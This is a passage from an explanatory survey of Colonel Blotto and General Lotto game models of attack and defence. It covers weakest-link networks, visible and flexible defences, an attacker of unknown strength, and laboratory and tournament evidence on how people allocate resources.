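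If one resource works equally well against both attacks, the defender should divide it in proportion to the square roots of the attacker's budgets. With attack budgets of 0.15 and 0.05, it should put 63% against the stronger attack and 37% against the weaker one. This gives it an 81% chance of survival, compared with 80% if it split the resource evenly or in proportion to the budgets.

The weakest-link structure can also appear within a single battlefield. *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden, 2025) studies games in which one side must lead in every type of resource to win a battlefield, while the other needs to lead in only one.

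### Networks with backups

Most infrastructure has some parts with backups and some without. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solve the game for any combination of the two. Their system is made up of separate groups of targets. A weakest-link group fails if any of its targets falls, and a best-shot group fails only if all of them do. The defender must keep every group working, and whoever bids more on a target wins it.

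As in Clark and Konrad's model, the players have no budgets and pay a constant price per unit of resources, so the results don't depend on whether a budget is fixed or holds only on average. Keeping the system running is worth v_D to the defender, and a breach is worth v_A to the attacker.

The solution depends on a measure of the system's exposure, which can be written as k. Each target in a weakest-link group adds 1 to k, and a best-shot group of m targets adds only 1/m in total. The defender's relative strength is

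α = v_D / (k × v_A).

If α is at least 1, the system survives with probability 1 − 1/(2α). After resource costs, the defender's average payoff is v_D − k × v_A and the attacker's is zero. If α is less than 1, the system survives with probability α/2, the defender's average payoff is zero, and the attacker's is v_A(1 − α). The survival probabilities match those of the General Lotto game, with 1/α in place of nb.

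In their example, the system has five groups in a row. Three are weakest-link groups of two targets each, and the other two are best-shot groups of five. The system has sixteen targets, but its exposure is only 6 + 2/5 = 6.4. If the defender values the system at 12.8 times what a breach is worth to the attacker, α is 2 and the system survives 75% of the time.

The attacker does not attack half the time. When it attacks, it chooses each weakest-link group with probability 31% and each best-shot group with probability 3%. It strikes one target in a weakest-link group but has to strike all five in a best-shot group. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, it bids the same amount on each of the five. The defender protects only one of them, chosen at random, so the attacker has to spend five units for each unit of defence it wants to match.

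Kovenock and Roberson prove that the payoffs and marginals are unique, although the joint distributions are not. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one group. Some earlier models assumed a single strike, but here the attacker could hit any number of targets and chooses to limit the attack. Most attackers in a laboratory version of the weakest-link game also struck a single target. If α is less than 1, the defender leaves the whole system unprotected with probability 1 − α.

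The exposure formula also shows that a backup is most useful for a target that has none. Adding one to any of the six such targets reduces exposure by 0.5, because either the target or its backup can then keep the system running. Adding a sixth target to one of the groups of five reduces exposure by only 0.03. In the example, adding a backup to one of the six targets without one raises the chance of survival from 75% to 77%.

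Some systems combine the two structures the other way round. Paarporn and Marden describe a network in which the defender needs one complete route from a source to a destination, so the attacker must block every route. Each route is a weakest-link group, because losing any node breaks it, and the other routes are backups. With three separate routes of four nodes each, the exposure is 4/3. If budgets hold on average and b = 0.1, the defender keeps a route open 93% of the time, compared with 80% if there were only one route.

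### Splitting a network in two

In a real network, the links determine which nodes back one another up. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) studies an attacker who wants to split a network into parts that can't reach each other. The players again pay for each unit of resources and have no budgets.

The targets that matter are the *minimal cut sets*, which are groups of nodes that split the network only if all of them are lost. The defender can keep a cut set safe by holding any one of its nodes, but has to do this for every cut set. If the cut sets don't overlap, the same formulas apply, and a cut set of m nodes adds 1/m to the exposure. The defender protects one random node in each cut set, which amounts to protecting a random *spanning tree*, a set of links that joins all the nodes without forming a loop.

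In a line of ten nodes, each of the eight inner nodes is a cut set by itself, so the exposure is 8. The defender doesn't need to protect the two end nodes, because losing one leaves the rest connected. Adding a link between the ends turns the line into a ring, which the attacker can split only by taking two nodes that are not neighbours. The cut sets of a ring overlap, but Kovenock and Roberson solve this case too and find an exposure of half the number of nodes, or 5. If the network is worth ten times as much to the defender as splitting it is to the attacker, the extra link raises the network's chance of survival from 60% to 75%.

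Overlapping cut sets of different sizes need separate treatment. In one example with eight nodes, the cut sets have two, three, one and one nodes, and the first two share a node. Adding the fractions would give an exposure of 2.83, but the correct exposure is 2.67. Kovenock and Roberson warn that in such cases the equilibrium may depend critically on the details of the network.

A star network, in which a hub connects to every other node, has an exposure of only 1 because only the loss of the hub splits it, so the defender can put all their resources there. But an attacker who took all the outer nodes would not have split the network by this definition, even though the hub would have nothing left to connect to.

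### Counting the links that survive

In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023) measure that kind of damage by the fraction of links that still work, which is the defender's payoff. A link works only if the defender holds the nodes at both ends, so each link is a weakest-link system of two targets. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

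Their main theorem covers *bipartite* networks, in which the nodes can be divided into two sides so that every link runs from one side to the other. Lines, stars, trees and rings with an even number of nodes are all bipartite. On every such network the defender's payoff is

1 − b if b is at most 1/2, and 1/(4b) if b is larger.

This is the weakest-link formula for two targets, and it doesn't depend on the number of nodes or how the links are arranged. At b = 0.1 the defender keeps 90% of the links on average, compared with 95% of the value when targets count separately.

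The shape of the network doesn't matter because every link has one end on each side, so an attacker who takes a whole side breaks every link. When b is at most 1/2, the attacker strikes with probability 2b, picking one side at random and dividing a random total among that side's nodes in proportion to how many links each has. The defender draws a random total and divides it among all the nodes by the same rule. In a star with five outer nodes, the hub gets half of the defender's resources and each outer node gets a tenth.

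Under these strategies, the defender keeps either every link or none. All the bids on one side rise and fall together, so if the attacker wins one node on that side, it wins them all. At b = 0.1, the payoff of 0.9 means a 90% chance of keeping the whole network and a 10% chance of losing all of it.

For networks that are not bipartite, Aghajan and colleagues prove only bounds on the share of links that the defender can guarantee. The lower bound is the bipartite payoff, so bipartite networks are the hardest to defend, and adding links to one can't reduce the defender's guaranteed share. An attacker has to take more nodes to break every link in a dense network, and if every pair of nodes has a link, it needs all the nodes but one. The upper bound depends on the number of nodes. With 100 nodes and b = 0.1, the guaranteed share lies between 0.900 and 0.949.

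The defender loses this protection if it uses a fixed plan that the attacker can predict. On a bipartite network, the attacker can then break every link whenever b is greater than 1/2, because one of the two sides must get at most half of the defender's budget. A defender who randomizes still keeps 42% of the links at b = 0.6. In simulations with 100 nodes, Aghajan and colleagues tested a fixed plan that gives each node resources in proportion to its number of links. It did much worse overall than randomizing, with its worst results on stars, rings and lines and its best on complete networks. The simulated attacker used an approximate method, so the fixed plan could have done even worse against a perfect attacker.

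The result that payoffs are the same for all bipartite networks also depends on budgets having to hold only on average. If budgets are equal and fixed and ties go to the attacker, the attacker can win every link of a star by putting its whole budget on the hub. In the General Lotto game, the defender can sometimes put as much as twice its budget on the hub, which is enough to keep a quarter of the links on average.

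## What if defences are already in place, or the attacker's strength is unknown?

In the games so far, both players commit all their resources at the same time, each knows the other's budget, and a unit of resource counts the same on every battlefield. A real operator usually starts with fences and firewalls that the attacker has already studied, and rarely knows how much the attacker can spend. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Most used the General Lotto game, in which budgets need to hold only on average, so their results only sometimes apply to fixed budgets.

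### Defences the attacker can see

Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, change the rule for winning a battlefield. If the defender bids x on target i and the attacker bids y, the defender wins when

x + p_i > q_i × y.

Here p_i is the protection already in place and q_i is the strength of one unit of attack, measured in units of defence. The usual game has p_i = 0 and q_i = 1 on every battlefield.

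When q_i = 1, an attacker's bid of p_i or less can't win, so the attacker either leaves the target alone or bids more than p_i. The defender sometimes adds nothing to the existing defence. If beating p_i would cost the attacker more than the target is worth to it, neither side bids and the defender keeps the target.

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, let the defender choose where the visible protection goes. Their example is antivirus software, which an attacker can study in advance, as opposed to intrusion detection, which the defender can keep moving. The defender first places P units in public. Then the defender, with R flexible units, and the attacker, with b, play a General Lotto game on top. The best public placement is in proportion to value. If P + R is at least b, their formula for the attacker's share simplifies to b/κ,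 where

κ = P + R + √(R² + 2PR).

The reason is similar to that in the ordinary game. In equilibrium, the defender's total protection on target i is P × v_i with probability P/κ, and otherwise uniform from P × v_i to κ × v_i. A bid of y that exceeds the visible protection therefore wins with probability y/(κv_i), so each unit of attack earns at most 1/κ on any target. With no visible protection, κ is 2R and the attacker's share is b/(2R), as in the ordinary game.

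For a defender with a total of 1 and an attacker with 0.6, the shares are as follows.

| Part of the defence that the attacker can see | Attacker's share |
|---|---|
| none | 0.300 |
| a tenth | 0.301 |
| half | 0.322 |
| nine tenths | 0.418 |
| all | 0.600 |

The defender loses almost nothing by fixing the first tenth of its defences, but loses 0.18 of the total value by fixing the last tenth. A small flexible reserve is enough to keep the attacker uncertain about every target.

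When half of the defence is visible, the attacker contests each server in the earlier example 51% of the time instead of 60%, but bids more on those it contests. On the crucial server, worth 0.28, it either bids nothing or bids between 0.14 and 0.52.

Paarporn and colleagues prove this only for budgets that hold on average, but in this example the defender's half of the result also holds for fixed budgets. The defender's flexible bids are either zero or uniform from zero upwards, like a weaker player's bids in the ordinary game, and the largest is 0.38, which is within its 0.5 of flexible resources. It can therefore couple the bids so that their total never exceeds its budget, and still hold the attacker to 0.322. The attacker's bids have a gap between zero and the visible protection, which Wang and Wang's theorem on couplings does not cover, so an attacker with a fixed budget may not be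 able to get 0.322.

### What a fixed unit is worth

Paarporn and colleagues compare a defender who has only flexible units with one who has only fixed units, and conclude that flexible units are at least twice as effective. If the flexible defender is at least as strong as the attacker, it takes exactly two fixed units to replace each flexible one. If the flexible defender has half the attacker's budget, it takes about 2.7, and the number grows without limit as that defender gets weaker, because fixed protection is worthless when the attacker has enough resources to beat it on every target.

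The exchange rate is much better for a defender who mixes fixed and flexible units. If the defender is at least as strong as the attacker, the first fixed unit is worth a full flexible unit, and each further one is worth less. Some fixed units are therefore worth buying whenever they cost less than flexible ones. Suppose a flexible unit costs 1, a fixed unit costs 0.5, and the defender has 1 to spend against an attacker with 0.6. Buying only flexible units or only fixed units leaves the attacker with a share of 0.3. The best plan spends two thirds of the money on fixed units and cuts that share to 0.225.

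A weaker defender should be more reluctant to buy fixed units. If its budget is half the attacker's resources, it should buy them only when they cost less than half as much as flexible ones. Against an attacker with 1 unit, a defender with 0.4 flexible units keeps 20% of the value, but only 12.5% if half of those units are fixed.

The attacker may also prepare in advance, for example by planting malware. Paarporn and colleagues solve this case for a single battlefield, where the attacker sees the defender's fixed investment and responds with its own. If the attacker could afford more fixed units than the defender, the defender does best to place nothing in advance.

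### Units that count for more on one side

The analyst can rescale the attacker's budget if q_i is the same for every target, but needs Vu and Loiseau's model if it differs between targets. They mention airports, where guarding a target may take several agents but attacking it may take only one terrorist.

When no defences are already in place, the equations imply that the attacker wins each target as often as it would if its whole budget were multiplied by q_i. Suppose the attacker's budget b is 0.6, the defender's is 1, and one unit of attack counts as three units of defence (q_i = 3) on targets that make up half of the total value. The attacker wins the ordinary targets 30% of the time and the others 72% of the time, as it would with a budget of 1.8. The defender's share of the total value falls from 0.7 to 0.49. The defender still puts an average of 48% of its resources into the half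 where it is at a disadvantage.

When both kinds of advantage are present, the players' two prices come from a pair of equations that has no simple solution. Vu and Loiseau prove that a solution always exists and give an efficient method for approximating it. Checking every case exactly would take time that grows exponentially with the number of battlefields. The resulting bids are an exact equilibrium when budgets only have to hold on average. For fixed budgets, they are exact only in special cases where a coupling is known. Otherwise, Vu and Loiseau use the earlier approximation that rescales independent bids.

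### An attacker of unknown strength

In *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), one player's budget is either high or low. That player knows which it is, but the rival knows only the two amounts and how likely each is, and so has to use one strategy against both. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) builds a signalling game on this model and reports that every such game has unique equilibrium payoffs, which are fully known.

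Whether uncertainty about the attacker's budget matters depends on whether the attacker could be the stronger side. Suppose the defender has 1 and the attacker has either 0.2 or 1, with equal probability. The stronger player's General Lotto bids don't depend on the other's budget, so the defender would bid the same way in both cases. The attacker wins 0.3 on average, and the defender would gain nothing from knowing the attacker's budget. The same is true of fixed budgets if the coupling condition holds for both possible attackers.

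Now suppose the attacker has a budget of either 0.5 or 2. A defender who knew it faced the weaker attacker would bid up to 2v_i on every target. Against the stronger one, it would leave each target undefended half the time and bid up to 4v_i otherwise. If it doesn't know which attacker it faces, its best strategy is a compromise in which it draws its bid on each target uniformly, with equal probability, from either 0 to about 1.24v_i or 0 to about 2.76v_i.

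| Attacker's budget | Attacker's share if the defender knows it | Attacker's share if the defender doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.862 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.577 |

Learning the attacker's budget would be worth about 0.077 of the total value to this defender. The weak attacker gains from secrecy because the defender prepares for a stronger one, and the strong attacker gains because the defender hasn't concentrated its resources enough. These figures hold only for average budgets.

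### Targets of unknown value

A defender often knows something the attacker doesn't, such as which of several servers holds the customer database. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) models this with one player who sees the battlefields' true values and another who knows only the probability of each set of values. Both players know who has the information. The paper defines the game for both fixed and average budgets, and reports that the value of the information is never negative. This makes sense in a constant-sum game, because an informed player can always ignore the information and guarantee at least as much as it could without it.

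A small General Lotto game shows how valuable private information can be. An operator and an attacker each have a budget of 1 and compete over two sites, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.2. Only the operator knows which is which. If both players knew, or neither did, each would get 0.5.

If only the operator knows, it gets 0.65 by bidding uniformly from 0 to 0.29 on the minor site and from 0.29 to 1.43 on the valuable one. The attacker's bids up to 0.29 can win only the minor site, and larger ones have some chance of winning the valuable one. These effects balance so that every unit the attacker bids earns 0.35, up to bids of 1.43. The attacker can also guarantee itself 0.35 by bidding on each site uniformly from 0 to 0.29 with probability 3/8, and uniformly from 0 to 1.43 otherwise.

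The information also makes up for a smaller budget, since an operator who has it would get half of the value with only about 65% of the attacker's budget. With fixed budgets, however, neither player could bid 1.43, so the strategies and the numbers would change.

### Several kinds of resource

A company needs different resources against phishing, malware and physical intruders, and a surplus of one may not make up for a shortage of another. In *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn and colleagues solve the case where the defender must match the attacker on every kind of resource to hold a target. Each kind has its own budget, which limits only the average amount allocated.

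The ratios of the attacker's budget to the defender's add up across the kinds of resource, as they do for a single system with a separate defence against each type of attack. If the attacker has a tenth of the defender's budget in each of three kinds, its expected share is 0.15, compared with 0.05 if there were one kind. As in the ordinary game, the number of targets and their values don't affect this share. For each target, the defender draws one random number that sets all of its bids there. The attacker uses at most one kind of resource on each target.

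They also ask what the players should buy if each has a set amount of money. In equilibrium, the attacker spends the same fraction of their money on each kind of resource as the defender does. If each of two kinds costs the defender 1 per unit, but the attacker pays 1 for the first and 4 for the second, both spend 80% on the first kind. The proportions in which the defender buys the kinds depend only on the attacker's prices. If training staff became twice as expensive for the defender, they would buy less of everything, but in the same proportions.

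In another version, neither player has a budget and each weighs its spending against what it wins. Let r be the sum, over all kinds, of the defender's price divided by the attacker's. When r is at most 1, the defender keeps a share of 1 − r/2. The paper also gives this figure as the defender's payoff after costs, and describes a sudden drop in that payoff at r = 1. But the defender spends r/2 in this equilibrium, so its payoff after costs should be 1 − r, which falls smoothly to zero as r reaches 1.

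If different resources can replace one another, the problem reduces to the ordinary game. Each player's budget is the sum of its resources, weighted by how effective each kind is.

In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's model, which lies between these extremes, a defence can work against several types of attack, but not equally well. They get a lower bound on the defender's chance of success by having the defender raise and lower all its defences together, and an upper bound by having the attacker use one type of attack at a time. In a random example with five types of attack, the bounds never differed by more than 3 × 10⁻⁸.

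The exact solution for two types shows how much it can help to have a tool that works against both. Suppose the attacker has 3 units for phishing and 1 for malware. The defender has 1 unit of staff training, which works only against phishing, and 8 units of software. If the software stops only malware, the system survives 16% of the time, because the attacker can concentrate on phishing. If the software also works against phishing at 80% of its strength, the defender should assign about 61% of it to phishing, and the system survives 53% of the time. These results also assume that each budget has to hold only on average.

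### Attackers who can hit only one target at a time

In the earlier example from Paarporn and Marden, the three battlefields are worth a half, a third and a sixth of the total, and the unrestricted player has a budget of 1. A player with the same budget who can bid on only one battlefield at a time gets 0.3 of the total instead of 0.5. Paarporn and Marden also give bounds for other budgets.

| Restricted player's budget | Its guaranteed share | Share without the restriction |
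|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 to 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.102 to 0.121 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

Limiting the attacker to one battlefield reduces a weak attacker's winnings slightly and a strong attacker's greatly. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker chooses the least valuable battlefield more than half the time, because the defender guards it least. With a budget of 1.5 or more, it always attacks the most valuable one, so it can never win more than half of the total value. Paarporn and Marden also computed approximate bounds for a player who can bid on two battlefields at a time. For larger budgets, that player did better than one limited to a single battlefield but worse than an unrestricted one.

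As in the weakest-link game, the figures depend on the attacker being able to save up for a larger strike. An attacker with a fixed budget of 0.25 would win nothing, because the defender could match that amount on all three battlefields.

### When the allocation is only the first move

Whether officers in a district catch an intruder depends on how many there are, where they patrol and which way the intruder goes. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) models this by having the players first divide their resources among the battlefields, then play a separate constant-sum game on each one. The payoffs in each game depend on how much each side has sent there. Unlike most of the models in this section, this one has fixed budgets.

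If the resource comes in whole units and the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each battlefield, an equilibrium always exists and an efficient algorithm can find it. The algorithm tracks how many units remain after each battlefield, and how likely the player is to send each number of units to the next one and to choose each action there, so it doesn't have to list every allocation.

They compared two ways of doing this calculation on games where each player's chance of winning a battlefield is proportional to their allocation there, and each player can double the stakes. With 40 battlefields and budgets of 150 and 100 units, a standard linear-programming solver took about 90 minutes. The faster version of a learning method, in which the two strategies repeatedly adjust to each other, took about a minute. With 50 battlefields and budgets of 200 and 100, the solver had not finished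 after seven hours, while the learning method took about 20 minutes.

Equilibria are harder to guarantee when the defender cares only about its lowest expected result on any one battlefield. This resembles a weakest-link objective, which is instead based on the chance that all battlefields hold. If both players divide resources, there may be no equilibrium even with whole units, but there always is one if only the defender divides resources.

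When players can divide their resources as finely as they like, Afiouni and colleagues consider only fixed allocations, with randomness only in the games on each battlefield. An equilibrium of this kind may not exist when both players allocate. It does exist if only the defender allocates, cares about its worst battlefield, and gets payoffs that change smoothly with its resources. The defender can then reveal how many officers it sends to each district and needs to hide only what they do there. In the ordinary Blotto game, a known allocation is easy to exploit, but here the attacker has no resources to allocate against it.

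To find such an allocation, their algorithm solves the game on each battlefield, moves some resources to the one where the defender is doing worst, and repeats. They tested it on a defender dividing 10 units among three patrol games. Earlier work had built these games, which last seven or eight steps each, from demographic and infrastructure data for a city's Chinatown. The defender's worst result levelled off within 1,000 rounds.

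The test shows that the algorithm can handle games of a realistic form, but it provides little evidence about how a city should divide its patrols. The patrol games used real data, but the researchers made up the effect of extra officers, using a formula with diminishing returns and random weights. They also did not compare the result with a simple alternative, such as an equal split.

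## Do real attackers and defenders behave as the model says?

To play a Blotto equilibrium, a person has to randomize over complete allocations without forming habits that an opponent could learn. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from students playing for small sums. These experiments show how people approach such games, but they are only indirect evidence of how criminal groups or utility companies behave.

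### Unequal budgets in the laboratory

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, recruited 128 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each pair, one student divided 200 tokens among eight boxes of equal value and the other divided 120, so b was 0.6. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the player with more tokens in a box won it, and 15 rounds in which a player's chance of winning a box equalled their share of the tokens in it.

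In Roberson's solution for the first rule, the stronger player's bid in each box is uniformly distributed from 0 to 50 tokens. The weaker player leaves each box empty 40% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. In Friedman's solution for the second rule, the stronger and weaker players divide their tokens evenly, putting 25 and 15 in each box respectively.

| Rule | Weaker player's share in equilibrium | Share in the experiment |
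|---|---|---|
| The higher bid wins | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Chance in proportion to bids | 0.375 | 0.36 |

When the higher bid won, the weaker players often abandoned some boxes and the stronger players usually put tokens in all of them, as in equilibrium. Only 0.5% of bids exceeded 50 tokens. Both sides bid very low and moderately high amounts more often than they would in equilibrium.

The shares are a weaker test than they seem, because a player facing an opponent who bids according to the equilibrium distributions earns the same from a wide range of allocations. For example, a stronger player who always puts 25 tokens in each box gets a share of 0.70 against an equilibrium opponent, although an opponent who noticed this habit could win four boxes with 102 tokens.

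Under the chance-based rule, bids clustered around 25 and 15 but varied widely. The spread narrowed with experience, but the proportion of exact equilibrium bids hardly changed, going from 45% in the first five rounds to 43% in the last five for the stronger players, and from 34% to 37% for the weaker ones.

### Habits, and who can see them

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared students who met a randomly chosen opponent in each round with students who faced the same opponent throughout. When the higher bid won, students with randomly chosen opponents repeated their bids much more.

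| Bids on a box left unchanged from one round to the next | Random opponents | Same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 52% | about 18% |
| Weaker player | 36% | 24% |

Players tended to bid more on a box they had just won when their opponents changed, but not when the opponent stayed the same. Repeating bids did not measurably reduce earnings against changing opponents. Against a fixed opponent, players earned more if they varied their bids on each box from round to round.

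The students therefore became less predictable when being predictable hurt them, though they did not become perfectly unpredictable. A routine may be good enough for a defender whose attackers each strike once and know nothing of the past. A defender whose attacker has been watching for months is closer to the second group.

### Attacks on a system that fails at its weakest link

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the game in which the attacker wins by breaching a single target. The 96 students played in pairs over four targets, and each paid for the tokens they used. Holding all four targets was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and winning was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. Half of the sessions used the higher-bid rule, and the other half used the chance-based rule.

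In equilibrium, an attacker attacks at most one of the four targets if the higher bid always wins, but attacks all four if a higher bid only improves the odds of winning.

| Rule and value of a breach | Attacker's chance of success: equilibrium | Attacker's chance of success: experiment | Attackers who hit at most one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bid wins, 40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 89% |
| Higher bid wins, 80 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 81% |
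| Chance-based, 40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Chance-based, 80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 51% |

Students playing as defenders for real money came close to the theory under the higher-bid rule. When a breach was worth 80, they should have randomly alternated between protecting all four targets, 62.5% of the time, and protecting none, 37.5% of the time. They protected all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time.

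The attackers' behaviour is harder to interpret, because more than half of them also attacked at most one target under the chance-based rule, where that is a mistake. Only 24% to 32% attacked all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the number of targets they need, which is one. That rule of thumb would produce nearly the right behaviour under the higher-bid rule even if nobody had reasoned about equilibrium.

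The mistake seems to have cost attackers little. Among those who spent no more than twice the equilibrium amount, attackers who attacked one target earned 3.8 tokens on average when a breach was worth 40, compared with 6.7 for those who attacked all four. When the heavier spenders are included, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, so the students could learn little from their results.

Players on both sides also overspent, by 21% to 47% under the chance-based rule and by up to about a fifth under the other rule. Overspending is common in contests where people pay for what they use, but it cannot happen in a Blotto game with fixed budgets. This may be one reason the shares in the first experiment were so close to the theory.

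### Rules of thumb

Web tournaments provide much larger samples. In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein collected entries from 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each person divided 120 troops among six battlefields once, and the computer played that allocation against everyone else's. A tie counted as a loss for both players, so the game was not constant-sum.

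| Allocation, in any order | Students who chose it | Average battlefields won |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on every battlefield | 11.4% | 2.33 |
| 30 on four, none on two | 11.2% | 2.92 |
| 120 on one | 4.7% | 0.99 |
| 24 on five, none on one | 2.8% | 3.12 |

The allocation 2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 won among both the students and the newspaper readers. It won an average of 3.83 battlefields against the students and 3.77 against the readers. The winner among the readers explained that two troops would beat anyone who had left one troop on an abandoned battlefield, and that 31 would beat the many people who had chosen 30.

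Arad and Rubinstein argue that people facing about 250 million possible allocations first decide how many battlefields to reinforce, then whether to avoid round numbers, and then which battlefields to favour, rather than comparing allocations one by one. Within each decision, they may think one or two steps ahead of a naive opponent. For example, someone who expects an even split reinforces five battlefields, and someone who expects an opponent to reinforce five reinforces four.

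Arad and Penczynski (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Reasoning in Competitive Resource Allocation Games*, got more direct evidence by having 249 students play in teams of two and explain their suggestions to each other in writing. At least 78% reasoned about features of an allocation, mostly how many battlefields to reinforce. Many simply wanted to win a certain number of battlefields and did not mention what opponents might do.

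The habits are systematic enough to exploit. In the web tournament, 62% of the students' bids ended in a zero. About a fifth of the students left the first battlefield empty and about a fifth left the last one empty, but only 11% did so for each of the two in the middle. The battlefields differed only in their position in the list, so an attacker who expected this pattern would attack the first and last battlefields first. Chowdhury and colleagues found a different bias. Their participants put more tokens in the first four of eight boxes than in the last four.

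People also vary their bids too little. In an experiment by Avrahami and Kareev that Arad and Rubinstein describe, both players divided 24 troops among eight battlefields. Equilibrium bids would be spread evenly from 0 to 6, but the vast majority of actual bids were between 2 and 4.

Language models may be no better than people at playing Blotto games. *Not Yet* (2026) compared the two in a tournament, and the people outperformed the models tested.

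### What equilibrium would have looked like

Arad and Rubinstein knew of no equilibrium analysis of their version of the game. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) describes an equilibrium in which each player sorts the six battlefields into three pairs, draws a whole number t from 0 to 40 with equal probability, and bids t on one battlefield of each pair and 40 − t on the other.

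Each amount from 0 to 40 then has probability 1/41 on every battlefield. Placing x troops in that range on a battlefield wins it with probability x/41, so anyone who uses all 120 troops and puts no more than 40 on any battlefield wins an average of 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields. The equilibrium still holds under the harsher rule for ties, because a tie is equally likely at every amount in the range.

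Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield, including the even split, belongs to some equilibrium strategy, which makes individual entries difficult to judge. But in equilibrium all the allocations in use would earn the same score. Scores in the tournament ranged from about 1 to more than 3.8, so the participants as a group were far from equilibrium.

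The paired equilibrium strategy wins at least 2.93 battlefields on average against any opponent. That is more than the even split won among the students, but well below the winner's 3.83. The winning allocation would have won only 2.93 against the paired strategy, so its advantage came entirely from the other participants being predictable. A defender who knows an attacker's habits can do better than the equilibrium strategy, but risks being wrong about those habits.

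Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also simulated two players who repeatedly choose the best reply to everything the other has done so far. After 50 million rounds, the even split was the most likely allocation, as in the tournament. Eight of the nine most popular human choices were among the simulation's top 30, ignoring the order of the battlefields. The tournament's winning allocation ranked 272nd in the simulation. The simulation resembles a population of experienced players, whereas the participants chose once, so the overlap is suggestive but doesn't explain the participants' choices.

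These experiments all use battlefields of equal value, so they don't directly test whether people would follow the solutions for unequal values, for instance by abandoning a crucial server as often as a minor one. *Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* reports an experiment with unequal battlefields, but its players compete for a majority instead of the largest total value.

### When spending only improves the odds

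The rule that the higher bid always wins is an assumption. Kovenock and Roberson regard it as suitable when luck plays little part in a contest or when the model already includes everything that matters. The rule may nearly hold when an attacker tries to break an encryption key with more computing power, but whether a guard notices an intruder depends much more on chance.

One formula covers both kinds of contest. If the two sides bid x and y, the first wins with probability

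x^r / (x^r + y^r).

At r = 1, this is the chance-based rule from the experiments, and as r grows, it approaches the rule that the higher bid wins. Kovenock and colleagues note that in a single contest where players pay for what they spend, every r above 2 produces the same equilibrium payoffs as the higher-bid rule. A contest can therefore involve a lot of luck and still have those payoffs. At r = 3, for example, a player who spends 50% more than the rival still loses 23% of the time. The result does not cover contests over several battlefields with fixed budgets.

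At r = 1, neither player needs to randomize, even if the battlefields have unequal values. Both divide their budgets in proportion to value, and the weaker player wins each battlefield with probability b/(1 + b). These amounts equal the average bids in the General Lotto game, but here the players can announce them.

An operator who isn't sure which rule applies can compare how much they would lose by guessing wrong. In the network with one server worth 0.28 and nine worth 0.08 each, the attacker has a budget of 0.6 and chooses the best reply to the defender's plan. The attacker's share of the value is as follows.

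| Defender's plan | The higher bid wins | Chance in proportion to bids |
|---|---|---|
| Give each server exactly its value | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Vary each amount at random from 0 to twice the server's value | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The operator loses an extra 6.5% of the total value if it randomizes when it doesn't need to, and an extra 26% if it uses the fixed plan when the higher bid wins. Randomizing is therefore safer here unless the operator is fairly confident that chance decides the contests.

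### If the attacker watches first

Real attackers often study their targets before they commit anything. What this costs the defender depends on what they can see.

If the attacker and defender agree on what each target is worth, seeing only the defender's probabilities does not help the attacker, because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds against any reply. The defender can publish the method as long as the allocation drawn at random stays secret.

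The situation is different when a player sees the allocation the opponent has actually drawn, as would happen if the players in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues moved one after the other under the higher-bid rule, with ties going to the stronger player.

| Order of moves | Weaker player's share |
|---|---|
| Both move at once | 0.30 |
| The weaker player sees the stronger player's tokens first | 0.50 |
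| The stronger player sees the weaker player's tokens first | 0 |

In the second case, the four boxes with the fewest tokens hold at most 100 in total, so the weaker player can always win those four with 120. The stronger player can prevent a fifth loss by putting 25 in every box, since winning five boxes would then take more than 125. Randomizing no longer helps, and the best plan is now the even split, which a patient observer could exploit in the original game.

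In the third case, the stronger player matches every bid. A defender who can detect an attack and move resources in time therefore gains more than one who only hides their allocation.

A randomly chosen patrol schedule can also stop being secret if the operator keeps it for a year, because the attacker has time to learn it.

### Stackelberg security games

Patrol researchers usually start from a different model, the Stackelberg security game. The defender has a limited number of units, such as patrol teams, and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities through surveillance and then chooses one target. The attacker has no budget to divide, and the outcome of the attack depends on whether a unit is at the target.

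The Blotto game with two sites worth 0.7 and 0.3 has almost this form. The attacker's average share is 0.21, even if it learns the probability that the operator will secure each site. If the attacker can see which site is secure on the day, the operator does best to always secure the more valuable site, and loses the other, worth 0.30.

When the two sides value targets differently, committing in public can help the defender. In the example of the hospital and the thief, the best of the three equilibria for the hospital gives it 0.827. If the hospital could credibly announce its strategy from that equilibrium, the thief could do no better than reply with its own strategy from the same equilibrium. The hospital would then not have to worry about which equilibrium the thief expected. This assumes that a thief with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for the hospital, which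 is standard in Stackelberg models but not obviously safe.

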